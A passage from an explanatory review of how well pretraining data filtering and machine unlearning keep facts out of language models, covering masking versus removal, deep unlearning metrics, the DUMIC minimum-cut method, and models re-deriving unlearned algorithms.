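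Loss is also a slightly unfair test of token filtering, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge for masking. A model never trained to produce a medical word will give it a low probability, even if it has learned something about what the word means. The exam and health questions were partly a check on this problem.

### What a masked word can still teach

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "People with Raynaud's disease often put on gloves before reaching into the freezer". The classifier might mark only "Raynaud's disease" as medical. Masking removes the training signal for predicting those words, but the name stays in the input when the model learns to predict "gloves" and "freezer".

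In symbols, the model trains to reduce

−Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gives it, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Setting mₜ to 0 deletes the term in which the model would have to predict the medical token. The token remains among the inputs for every later prediction. When the model improves its guess of "gloves", the update can change how it processes "Raynaud's disease", so it may learn that the name goes with gloves and cold.

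Masking can therefore leave traces attached to a name, which helps the model make inferences. In the city experiment, the model could collect hundreds of distances under the label City 50337. Under masking, "Raynaud's disease" could be a similar label, collecting evidence from every document that mentions it. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility, citing *Connecting the Dots*. With removal, the model sees a placeholder before "gloves" and can't link the sentence to a particular disease.

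Their fine-tuning results are consistent with such a trace. To bring the largest models back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, the researchers needed about four times as many tokens after removal as after masking. This difference doesn't prove there is a trace, because a model trained with removal also has to adapt to having medical words in its input at all, and that alone could slow it down.

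The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal states to separate medical words from other words. At least at the larger sizes, it worked nearly as well on models trained on filtered text as on the unfiltered model. It may mostly have been separating words familiar to the model from unfamiliar ones, which would require the model to have very little knowledge of medicine. In a similar test on the smallest models, separating neurology from infectious disease, results were clearly worse for those trained with token filtering.

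### Why results on scale seem to conflict

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, both in Rathi and Radford's experiments and in the protein models trained without viral data. Yet GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden values from scattered evidence. Larger models can be both more affected by filtering and better at getting around it, because the two results measure different things.

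The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Suppose the filtered models' loss also follows a straight line on the logarithmic plot, but a flatter one:

L_f = b · C^(−β), with β smaller than α

Setting this equal to the unfiltered models' loss and solving for the slowdown gives

S = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)

The exponent of C is positive because β is smaller than α, so the slowdown grows with compute. As long as β is above zero, the filtered model's loss still falls. Larger filtered models therefore learn more about medicine, but unfiltered models improve faster.

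If a topic consists of 1,000 facts, a small unfiltered model might learn 200 of them and a small filtered model 100. A large unfiltered model might learn 900 and a large filtered model 150. The gap grows from 100 facts to 750, so filtering looks far more effective at the larger size. But the large filtered model has still learned 50 facts that the small filtered model did not, and any of those could be the one the developer wanted to withhold.

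A model's average loss on a topic is also almost no guide to whether it knows a single fact. Suppose a medical test set has a million tokens, and learning one withheld fact raises the model's probability for 20 of them from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only about 0.00009, too little to see on a plot. A filtered model can also predict medical text poorly overall and still infer a quantity that many of its remaining documents depend on.

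Filtering could also fail for larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might be "U-shaped", with sufficiently large models learning dangerous material from a few samples that the filter missed. In their tests, randomly flipping a small share of the classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion.

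Neither they nor O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a frontier-scale model could derive a specific withheld fact in several steps. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, were not competitive with other open models of their size, and answered without writing out any reasoning. Asking questions about a whole topic also doesn't show which facts follow from the remaining text. To test derivation, researchers would have to choose a withheld fact, confirm that the filtered corpus still implies it, and see whether a strong model can derive it.

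### Filtering weapons data, single facts and Rust

Developers of large commercial models have published less about their filtering. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before pretraining. The filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline and preserved useful capabilities. If this means that the margin above chance shrank by a third, two-thirds of it remained. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed somewhat more of the margin on their multiple-choice test, but the two tests contain different questions. In both cases, the remaining score could come from documents the filter missed, guessing or inference.

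*Under the Influence* (2026) comes closer to withholding single facts. It removes the training text that supports facts in a benchmark, trains a new model on the rest, and compares it with a model trained on the full corpus. Accuracy on the affected facts fell by only 3.2 points with Wikipedia as the corpus and 3.7 points with a second corpus.

The model trained on all of Wikipedia scored just 13.4% on the benchmark, so it had learned few facts that filtering could remove. This is a simpler explanation for the small drop than the models having inferred the facts from other text. Filtering even corrected some answers. In one example, the filtered model matched Prague with the Czech Republic after the full model had failed to. The paper attributes this to interference between different kinds of fact in a multiple-choice test, which removing text can reduce. A filtered model can therefore give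 the right answer without having learned it from a missed copy or inferred it.

Programming gives a clearer example of knowledge carrying over from related material. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text filtered to exclude the programming language Rust, then tested whether the model could write Rust. About 17.6% of its programs followed Rust's rules well enough to compile (be translated into code a computer can run), compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. Rust shares much of its structure with other programming languages, so the filtered model may have generalised from those, although some Rust could also have slipped through the filter.

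The researchers then continued training both models on unfiltered text. After 500 million tokens, 37.4% of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 41.1% of the other model's, and the margins of error overlapped. This training closed most of the gap, even though only part of the text can have been Rust. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' models had resisted training on about 300 million tokens taken entirely from papers on the missing topic.

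The two experiments used different tests and training settings. The Rust model continued training at its original learning rate, which controls the size of each update, whereas O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned at a much lower rate than they had used in pretraining. Even so, the difference is what one would expect if related knowledge helps a model learn a withheld topic. A model that has learned other programming languages needs to learn only how Rust differs from them, while a specialised finding in biology may have no close equivalent in the remaining text.

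## If other facts imply a deleted fact, has it been unlearned?

Under the definition Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, a fact hasn't been unlearned if it can be deduced from other facts the model still gives. For example, an unlearning method may stop a model from naming Camila Flores's child. But if the model can still say that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier Ross is Wyatt Ross's father, anyone who asks for those two facts can deduce that Wyatt is her child. The definition applies whether or not the model can combine the two facts itself.

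Supporting facts are probably a bigger problem for unlearning than for broad filtering, which removes many of them along with the topic. Developers who use unlearning often want to remove a short list of facts from a model that has already learned the related facts.

### Superficial and deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple, so (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila's child is Wyatt. Logical rules state which facts imply others. The rule for this case is

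(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

where ∧ means "and". If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child.

Let K be the set of facts the model holds and R the set of rules. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), contains K and every fact derived by applying the rules repeatedly, each time to the enlarged set, until they yield nothing new.

If an unlearning method removes a set of facts U, the model retains the rest, written K \ U. The method has deeply unlearned a fact k if

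k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

which means that nobody can use these rules to deduce k from the retained facts. If the method has removed k but k is still in the closure of what remains, the unlearning is superficial.

Suppose K contains only the three facts about Camila, Wyatt and Xavier. Removing only the target is superficial, because the rule can still derive it from the other two facts. Removing the target and the fact about Wyatt's father is deep, because Camila's marriage alone implies nothing about Wyatt. Removing all three facts is also deep, but the model then forgets Camila's marriage unnecessarily.

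Wu and colleagues therefore define a minimal deep unlearning set, U*, as a set of facts whose removal deeply unlearns the target, when removing only part of the set would not. In this example, the target forms one such set with the fact about Wyatt's father and another with the fact about Camila's husband. Both meet the definition, so someone has to decide which supporting fact the model should lose.

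### Measuring how deep the unlearning goes

A method can remove too little or too much, so Wu and colleagues use two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

Recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

The vertical bars count the facts in a set, and U ∩ U* is the facts that U and U* have in common. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model keeps, using the same U*:

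Accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

For example, suppose the model holds the three family facts and seven unrelated ones, and a method removes the target and one unrelated fact. The method has removed one of the two facts in either minimal set, so recall is 0.5. The model keeps seven of the eight facts outside that set, so accuracy is 0.875.

Recall is 1 exactly when the method has deeply unlearned the target. At any lower value, the remaining facts and the rules still imply the target, as they do here at 0.5. A recall of 0.9 means that the method has removed most of what it needed to but left at least one way to deduce the target, so it shouldn't be read as the fact being 90% gone.

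Finding the U* that gives the highest recall is hard because there can be many candidates. If ten separate pairs of facts each imply the target, a minimal set must include one fact from each pair, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. In a real family the pairs overlap, and the rules may restore a removed fact from others, so each choice affects the rest. Wu and colleagues note that the problem can be NP-hard in general, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve it exactly in reasonable time as the number of facts grows.

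The paper instead samples the possible sets. Its algorithm starts with the target, finds every combination of facts that implies it, and removes one fact at random from each combination. It does the same for each removed fact, in case the rules could restore it, then puts back any fact whose removal was unnecessary. Repeated many times with different random choices, the algorithm found 6 to 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts in the dataset. Missing a set can only lower the maximum in the formula, so the estimated recall may understate a method's success but can't overstate it.

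### The first benchmark, in 2024

Wu and colleagues needed a complete list of facts and rules to calculate recall. The real knowledge bases they considered had gaps. Some listed country A as a neighbour of country B without listing B as a neighbour of A. So the researchers invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. A set of 48 rules connects the family relationships.

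The score depends on those rules. The paper prints ten rules for deducing that someone is a person's child, and two of them, read literally, would also count a daughter's husband or a son's wife as a child. This may be a misprint, but if the scoring used the rules as printed, it would make a method's unlearning look superficial for keeping a fact that doesn't imply the deleted one.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on the invented facts: GPT-2 XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then tried to remove 55 target facts, five for each of 11 family relationships, one at a time. They compared four methods:

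- Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It changes the weights to make the target text less likely.
- Negative preference optimization also makes the target text less likely, but limits how far the model can move from the original.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it has learned the target text far too well, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in weights from the original model.
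- Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy, but lowers the probabilities of the tokens that the copy favours instead of changing the weights.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy for any model. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2. At that accuracy, the model lost roughly 160 of the dataset's 700 or so facts when one fact was removed. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss, so the larger loss came from trying to remove the supporting facts too. A single target could require the removal of more than ten facts.

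A recall threshold of 0.8 is lenient, since the target can still be deduced at any recall below 1. The Who's Harry Potter method rarely reached 0.8. It only changes the probabilities of tokens that the overtrained copy favours, so strengthening it eventually has no further effect.

The losses were worse among facts close to the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of at least 0.8 on the two Llama models, accuracy was above 0.8 for birth years, birthplaces and jobs, but only about 0.6 for family relationships. Every method except Who's Harry Potter did better on the Llama models than on the two smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models represent the connections between facts better, which would help unlearning spread to the right facts.

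These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and even Llama 3 8B from 2024, and all four models had learned the invented families through fine-tuning. Facts learned in pretraining may behave differently, especially well-known ones. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models had more trouble forgetting popular entities and often lost related knowledge in the process, while rare facts were much easier to remove without side effects. The people in Wu and colleagues' benchmark were all equally obscure, so it couldn't have shown this difference.

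*DUSK* (2026) tests another source of side effects, where a document to be forgotten also contains facts that appear in other documents and that the model should keep. Nine recent methods often removed the document's wording, but they either lost shared facts or failed to forget the facts they were meant to remove.

### Real facts and uncertain inferences

Real evidence is often less certain than the rules in an invented family. One example in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a 2025 paper by Wei, Niu and colleagues, is a Toronto building called Brookfield Place. (The 2026 paper on hidden representations described earlier has the same main title.) The target fact was that the firm B+H Architects created the building. After unlearning, the model was no longer sure of this, but it was still fairly sure that B+H was known for its connection with a company called Brookfield Office Properties, and that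 this company owned Brookfield Place. Those two facts suggest that B+H designed the building, but they don't prove it.

Wei and colleagues took their facts from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts based largely on Wikipedia and Wikidata. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and for each model they chose 200 target facts that it already held. To find the supporting facts, they started from the subject of the target and asked the model about related facts, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as options. They then continued from each new person or thing, for up to three steps.

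A supporting fact counted only if the model answered "Yes" with an entropy of no more than 1 bit. Entropy measures how evenly a model divides its probability between the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. It is zero when the model is certain, and 1 when the model is torn equally between two options. In the Brookfield example, the entropy of the target rose from 0.252 to 1.127, which is above the limit. The two supporting facts rose only to 0.512 and 0.441.

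A separate language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then acted as judge. It saw only the supporting facts and the model's confidence in each, and rated how strongly they implied the target on a scale from 0 to 5. Effectiveness is the average relative fall in that rating:

effectiveness = average of (rating before − rating after) / rating before

The researchers tested 40 combinations of five unlearning methods with different models and training set-ups. They also calculated the same score from the model's confidence in the target alone. Adding the supporting facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most combinations and by over 30% in more than half.

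Some of these percentages exaggerate the difference because the method had barely worked to begin with. One method's score on Llama fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. Other cases are more informative. On Qwen, one method scored 0.609 when the test covered only the target and 0.457 when it also covered the supporting facts.

Only two of the 40 combinations scored above 0.9 with the supporting facts included, and both also changed many answers about nearby facts. The one on Llama scored 0.904 but left only about 18% of the nearby answers unchanged, while the one on Qwen scored 0.941 and left about 61% unchanged. Negative preference optimization, with LoRA and question-style training, came much closer to removing only the intended facts on Llama. It scored 0.585 and left 94% of the nearby answers unchanged, and only 6% of the supporting facts remained. The same set-up scored 0.004 on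 Qwen, so it can't be relied on.

To check the judge, the researchers compared its ratings on 50 targets with those of three PhD students and found a strong correlation. Where they disagreed, the students had sometimes missed a route through 50 or more supporting facts, and the judge had sometimes missed an inference that took several steps. The judge's rating is therefore an estimate of what a capable outsider could work out from the model's answers, not of whether the smaller model could do so itself.

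Newer benchmarks also use real facts. *GONE* (2026) takes chains of facts from Wikidata, such as one that links a film to its director and the director to a country. It also includes a set of associations, such as what an object is used for.

### Asking about the same fact another way

Sometimes an unlearned fact reappears without any deduction. In one test, a model had unlearned that an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was best known for French literature. It named travelogues when asked which genre he was most known for, but answered French literature when asked "For which genre of literature is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti best recognized?"

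*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 unlearning methods, using rephrased questions and three other kinds. In its example, a model is meant to forget that Prince Charles's son is Prince William. The other three kinds of question might call Charles by his full name, ask who William's father is, or ask for the birthday of Charles's son.

The birthday question was the kind that unlearning affected least. Models treated with the 13 methods scored between 82 and 99 out of 100 on such questions for overlap with the correct answer, while a model that had never trained on the facts to be forgotten scored 49.

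This is weaker evidence that unlearning is superficial than it seems, because many of the methods had hardly removed even the original facts. On direct questions about Harry Potter, all 13 methods left Llama 2 7B with a score of at least 87, compared with about 44 for a model that had never trained on those facts. The researchers had adjusted each method to preserve the model's other abilities, which may have weakened the unlearning. When a model still answers the direct question, its answers to related questions don't show whether it could reconstruct a fact it had lost.

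The birthday question also differs from the deduction about Camila and Wyatt because it tests whether the model can use the deleted fact to reach another answer. Deep unlearning concerns whether the deleted fact can be deduced from other facts. A model could pass either test and fail the other.

The researchers found that the correct answer rose quickly in the ranking of likely next words in the models' middle layers and stayed near the top in the last layers. To address this, they designed PERMU, a method that adds random noise to the words naming the subject, so the model can't identify whom the question is about. PERMU records the probabilities the model then assigns to possible next words, subtracts a fraction of the original probabilities, and trains the model towards the result. On one set of facts about invented authors, PERMU reduced the average probability of the original answers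 to 39%, compared with 79% for the best earlier method. The figure for a model never trained on the facts was 15%.

PERMU helped much less with birthday-style questions, where it scored 86. The 2026 conference version extends the comparison to 15 methods and to models with up to 13 billion parameters, and again finds target facts in the intermediate layers after unlearning.

### Cutting the cheapest supporting facts

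A developer who can list the supporting facts could remove all of them, but the model might then lose far more knowledge than necessary. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to remove only as many as needed. Their method, DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), chooses which facts to remove, and an existing unlearning method removes them.

DUMIC first searches for supporting paths, which are chains of facts that connect the target's subject to its object. If the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, one path runs from Ron to his father, Arthur, and from Arthur to Ginny. The search starts by asking the model for facts about Ron and listing every person or thing in the answer. It also uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal states into words, to find names that the model was processing but left out of its answer.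 It then asks the model whether and how each name is connected to Ron. It repeats this process from each connected name until it reaches Ginny or the limit on path length.

Many of these paths are useless. For example, Ron and Ginny might know the same person, but that wouldn't make them siblings. A language model therefore judges whether the facts on each path, taken together and without any other information, support the target. DUMIC then turns each fact into a question with four possible answers and an "Unknown" option, and keeps the fact only if the model picks the right answer with enough confidence.

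Finally, DUMIC chooses what to remove. A cut is a set of facts that includes at least one from every path. Each fact t has a cost c(t) equal to the model's confidence in it, and DUMIC picks the cut C with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ c(t) over the facts t in C

Suppose the target is again that Camila's child is Wyatt, and that Camila also has a daughter called Zoe. With invented confidences, the model might hold two supporting paths:

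| Path | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|
| Through Xavier | Camila's husband is Xavier (0.9) | Wyatt's father is Xavier (0.6) |
| Through Zoe | Camila's child is Zoe (0.8) | Wyatt's sister is Zoe (0.7) |

The two facts about Camila have a total confidence of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Removing one fact about Camila and one about Wyatt would give a total of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 or 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The minimum cut removes both facts about Wyatt, for a total of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Including the target, this means unlearning three facts instead of five. If both paths had shared a single fact with a confidence of 0.95, removing only that fact would have lowered the total to 0.95.

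Finding such a cut is quick, even in a large network. It is much easier than finding Wu and colleagues' best minimal set, because DUMIC only has to disconnect two points and doesn't have to follow every rule. However, joining the verified paths into one network can create new routes that imply nothing, and DUMIC cuts those too. DUMIC would also miss an inference that isn't a path, such as ruling out every other possible answer.

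A model's confidence in a fact is only a rough guide to the fact's value, because a fact with low confidence could still matter a great deal to a user. In the example, choosing the cut that removes the least confidence keeps the facts about Camila's family but deletes those about Wyatt's father and sister.

### What the cut saved

Wang, Niu and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They used language models to extract 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books, then chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths as targets for each model. The targets and all the supporting facts the search found totaled 616 for Qwen and 639 for Gemma. The cuts reduced the number of facts to unlearn to 236 for Qwen and 232 for Gemma.

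Their effectiveness score differs from the one in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, although both papers call it the Unlearning Effectiveness Score. It uses the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the supporting facts. If the model gets any fact on a path wrong or answers "Unknown", the path scores 1. Otherwise the score is

1 − (path confidence after / path confidence before)

where the path confidence is the model's confidence in its least certain fact. The result is an average over the paths for each target, and then over the targets.

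In the example, the path through Xavier has a confidence of 0.6 before unlearning. If the model still gives the right answers after unlearning but the lowest confidence has fallen to 0.3, the path scores 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If the model now gets Wyatt's sister wrong, the path through Zoe scores 1, and the average of the two paths is 0.75.

With gradient ascent as the unlearning method, the results were:

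| Model | Facts removed | Effectiveness | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| | Targets only | 0.799 | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
| | Targets only | 0.552 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 90.5% | 69.8% |
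| | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |

Removing every supporting fact caused Gemma to collapse. The cut avoided this and was more effective than removing only the targets, though Gemma still lost more than a tenth of its reasoning score. Full removal damaged Qwen less, so the cut had less damage to prevent. The order of effectiveness on Qwen was the same with four other unlearning methods, and the cut beat removing only the targets with every method on both models.

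Extra training with an aggressive method may have done much of the harm to Gemma, and losing the supporting facts probably didn't make its collapse inevitable. Gradient ascent made the model unusable after one pass through 639 examples, nearly three times as many as the cut required. SimNPO, a gentler method, made five passes through the same examples. It scored 0.809 for effectiveness and left 79% of nearby answers unchanged, and the model scored 70.6% on reasoning.

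The effectiveness score didn't reflect the harm. Gemma scored a perfect 1.000 when it could no longer answer anything usefully, because any wrong answer breaks a path, whatever the reason for it. The same model still scored 73.8% on MMLU, down from 76.0% before unlearning. The MMLU test ranked the possible answers by probability and didn't require the model to write anything. Much of the model's knowledge may have survived, and the damage may have mainly affected how it produced answers.

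### What target-only unlearning had already done

The score of about 0.8 for removing only the targets from Qwen is surprising because it measures supporting facts, which were not targets. The other methods scored similarly, except for one at 0.555. Unlearning a fact about the Weasleys seems to have damaged the model's knowledge of other facts about them.

The damage can't have been spread evenly over the neighbourhood. After gradient ascent, 11.5% of answers about other nearby facts had changed. If supporting facts had changed equally often and independently, about 22% of two-fact paths and 31% of three-fact paths would have contained a changed answer. Lower confidence would add to this, but probably not enough to reach 0.8.

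Some of the overlap may be direct. The researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, so the targets probably came from tightly connected groups of characters. For example, if Ron and Fred are siblings, and Fred and Ginny are siblings, then Ron and Ginny are siblings. If all three facts were targets, removing two of them would break a path to the third without damaging any fact that wasn't a target.

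The researchers also checked whether DUMIC did better only because it trained on more examples. They expanded the target-only training set from 100 to 236 examples to match DUMIC's. This raised the gradient ascent score from 0.799 to 0.871, so the gap between the two approaches fell from 0.127 to 0.055. For negative preference optimization, the gap fell from 0.132 to 0.033. DUMIC still scored higher with all five methods, so choosing supporting facts helped, but by less than the main results suggest. DUMIC also changed more of the nearby answers with every method. With negative preference optimization, 77.7% of them stayed the same after DUMIC, compared with 87.0% after target-only training.

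With LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, removing only the targets from Qwen hardly weakened the supporting facts. Scores ranged from −0.643 to 0.109, where a negative score means the model became more confident in the supporting facts overall. DUMIC raised the gradient ascent score from 0.109 to 0.789, but the model's reasoning score fell to 62.2%. One of the five methods still scored slightly below zero with DUMIC. So the damage to supporting facts that made target-only unlearning look fairly deep depends on how the developer changes the weights.

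### More targets and missing paths

DUMIC became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen, its score was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The score for SimNPO fell the most, from almost 1 to 0.49.

The researchers had ranked the targets by number of supporting paths, so each enlargement of the set added facts with fewer known paths. They suggest that the search may have missed more of the paths to these later targets. If the first 100 targets had kept their average of 0.92, the second 100 would have averaged about 0.54. The results don't show whether that happened or whether all the targets became harder to unlearn as the set grew. Either way, a developer might want to remove far more than 200 facts from a field of knowledge.

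Even among the first 100 targets, the search found at least one usable path for only 96% on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, although the reference list extracted from the books had paths for all of them. Without the Jacobian lens, the figures were 91% and 76%. The search took an average of 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma, so a more thorough search would be practical for a short list of targets.

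The books also made the search easier to check. All the relevant facts come from seven novels, so Wang, Niu and colleagues could compare the paths they found with a reference list, which nobody has for a living person or a scientific field.

### Broken paths and actual deductions

DUMIC's effectiveness score measures only the model's confidence in selected supporting facts. It excludes the target and never tests whether the model can derive it from other facts, so the score could overstate or understate how well the target has been unlearned.

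A low score doesn't mean the model would reconstruct the target. Models often fail to combine two facts they can recall separately, as they did with Russ and Hay. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* finds that models holding both facts combine them reliably when the second step resembles combinations from training, but fail when it doesn't. So someone could deduce the target from an intact path, but the model may not be able to.

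Even when the score is high, the model may still be able to infer the target. The search may have missed a path to it, or the model may still hold a supporting fact that it no longer gives in a multiple-choice test. Only other checks, such as retraining, could show how easily that fact comes back.

A more direct test would ask questions whose answers depend on the deleted fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes six ways a model might reach the answer. The model could follow a chain of facts, apply a general rule to a particular case, recognise the same thing under another name, combine several conditions, eliminate the alternatives, or reason backwards from an outcome that didn't happen. A path through Xavier Ross covers only chains of facts. If the model has learned that one of four children is Camila's and that the other three have different mothers, it could identify Wyatt by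 elimination without using his father's name.

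## Can a model without the fact still derive it or look it up when asked?

Suppose an unlearning method removes everything a model has learned about Camila Flores and her family. If the model can search the web, it may still find one page that names her husband and another that names Wyatt's father, and deduce that Wyatt is her child. This only requires knowing what words like "husband" and "father" mean, and no developer would want to remove that knowledge.

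### Inference during training and inference on request

In the city experiment, GPT-3.5 probably worked out that City 50337 was Paris while it was training, so its finished weights already contained the answer. In inference on request, the weights don't contain the answer. The model derives it after the question arrives by combining premises from its weights, the prompt or documents it finds by search.

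Writing out the steps helps because each step becomes part of the input for the next. Once a model has written that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, it only has to identify Xavier's child. The models that couldn't directly give the birthplace of Russ's wife did well when they could write her name first. With a long chain of thought, a model can also detect a mistake and try another approach.

A model can calculate the time for a two-metre pendulum in the same way, one operation at a time. The formula is the only trace it needs, and if a user supplied that in the prompt, the model would need only arithmetic.

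### Bringing removed knowledge back through the prompt

*UnUnlearning* distinguishes axioms, which are given facts, from theorems, which follow from them. In its example, the axioms are features of animals. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, and it still has the concept of a cat. A user can therefore define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

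In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, x a question about the removed knowledge, and c some text that the user adds to the prompt. The claim is that a user can find a c for which

M̂(c + x) ≈ M(x)

The paper applies this even to exact unlearning, which produces a model statistically indistinguishable from one that never trained on the removed data. No unlearning method can remove more than that, so a better method won't solve the problem if a user can teach the concept to a model that never learned it.

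The paper reports no experiments, and the practical importance of its argument depends on what c has to contain. If c is a document that states the answer, the user already has the knowledge and the model only has to read it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were close to this case when they answered questions about an abstract in the prompt. The argument is more worrying if c only describes what the user wants and the model can work out the rest. A tiger can be defined in one line as a cat with two more features, but a finding that rests on years of experiments would need a much longer c, probably including the results.

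*UnUnlearning* recommends content filters but predicts that they will have limits too, because the same query can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Even a refusal can help a malicious user by showing that a request was on the right track.

### Removing information and preventing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* distinguishes removal from suppression, two goals that people often treat as one. Removal means that chosen training data no longer influence the weights, and the surest way to achieve it is to retrain without those data. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely, whatever the weights contain. The paper argues that achieving one goal does not achieve the other, because a suppressed fact may still be in the weights, and a model may still produce something that resembles the removed data.

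Its examples vary in strength. CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, yet it can produce pictures that resemble Mickey Mouse. The licensed images included personal photographs that showed him, so this is closer to a case where copies were left in the training data than to one where the model deduced what he looks like.

The paper also suggests that a model could generate a phone number even if the developer had deleted every appearance of it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. That is true but not very worrying, because there are ten billion ten-digit strings, and if a model happened to produce the right one, its output wouldn't show the user that it was right.

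A stronger example involves someone whose records the developer has removed. The model has still learned general patterns from the records of similar people. If a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model may use these patterns to infer something about the person's health. The inference is only probable, but even a wrong one can violate the person's privacy. California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer.

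Suppressing a topic can also require the developer to keep knowledge of it in a filter, even after removing it from the main model. For example, a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man probably has to learn what Spider-Man looks like.

### Reinventing algorithms after unlearning

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models could derive algorithms they had unlearned. They used 20 well-known ones, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Algorithms suit this test because someone can in principle invent them by thought alone.

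The researchers unlearned one algorithm at a time from three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained the models on questions about the algorithm and rewarded readable answers that didn't reveal it. They kept programming problems out of this training so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse them. Afterwards, a judge model classified 90% to 96% of each model's responses to test questions as revealing nothing about the algorithm.

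Each model then received programming problems that called for the missing algorithm, with a time limit based on how fast that algorithm should run. It could run code, submit solutions and get feedback on failed attempts from a verifier, which by default was the same unlearned model in a different role. The researchers ran 128 trials per algorithm at each hint level. The table gives the average success rate, and the last column gives the number of algorithms that a model recovered at least once without a hint.

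| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint | Recovered without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 10 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 6 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B (thinking) | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 11 of 20 |

Before unlearning, the two thinking models, which write long chains of thought, solved almost every problem. Without hints, there were nine algorithms that none of the three unlearned models ever recovered. Qwen's thinking model did much better than the Instruct model of the same size, as one would expect if written reasoning helps. But it was also better at mathematics and programming before unlearning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

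The models usually recovered algorithms with a simple central idea. Kadane's algorithm finds the consecutive stretch of a list of numbers with the largest total, and all three models recovered it in more than 80% of trials. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the obvious eight, using combinations of sums that few people would think to try. No model recovered it without a step-by-step hint, but with that hint Gemma succeeded in 88% of trials. A textbook page found by search could help in much the same way, so a model that can't derive an algorithm may still be able to use it after looking it up.

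Some of the successes may be memory rather than derivation. The unlearning worked least well on Dijkstra's algorithm. Between 18% and 28% of test responses still revealed something about it, and Gemma recovered it in 88% of trials. But Qwen's thinking model recovered Kadane's algorithm 96% of the time even though its test responses revealed nothing about it, which looks more like derivation.

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on what the models could derive with no memory of the algorithm. This holds only if unlearning didn't also damage the skills needed to derive it. Gemma's score on competition mathematics problems fell from 82% to 53% after it unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Qwen's thinking model lost only about one point on the same problems and also failed to recover that algorithm without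 a hint, so damage can't fully explain these failures.

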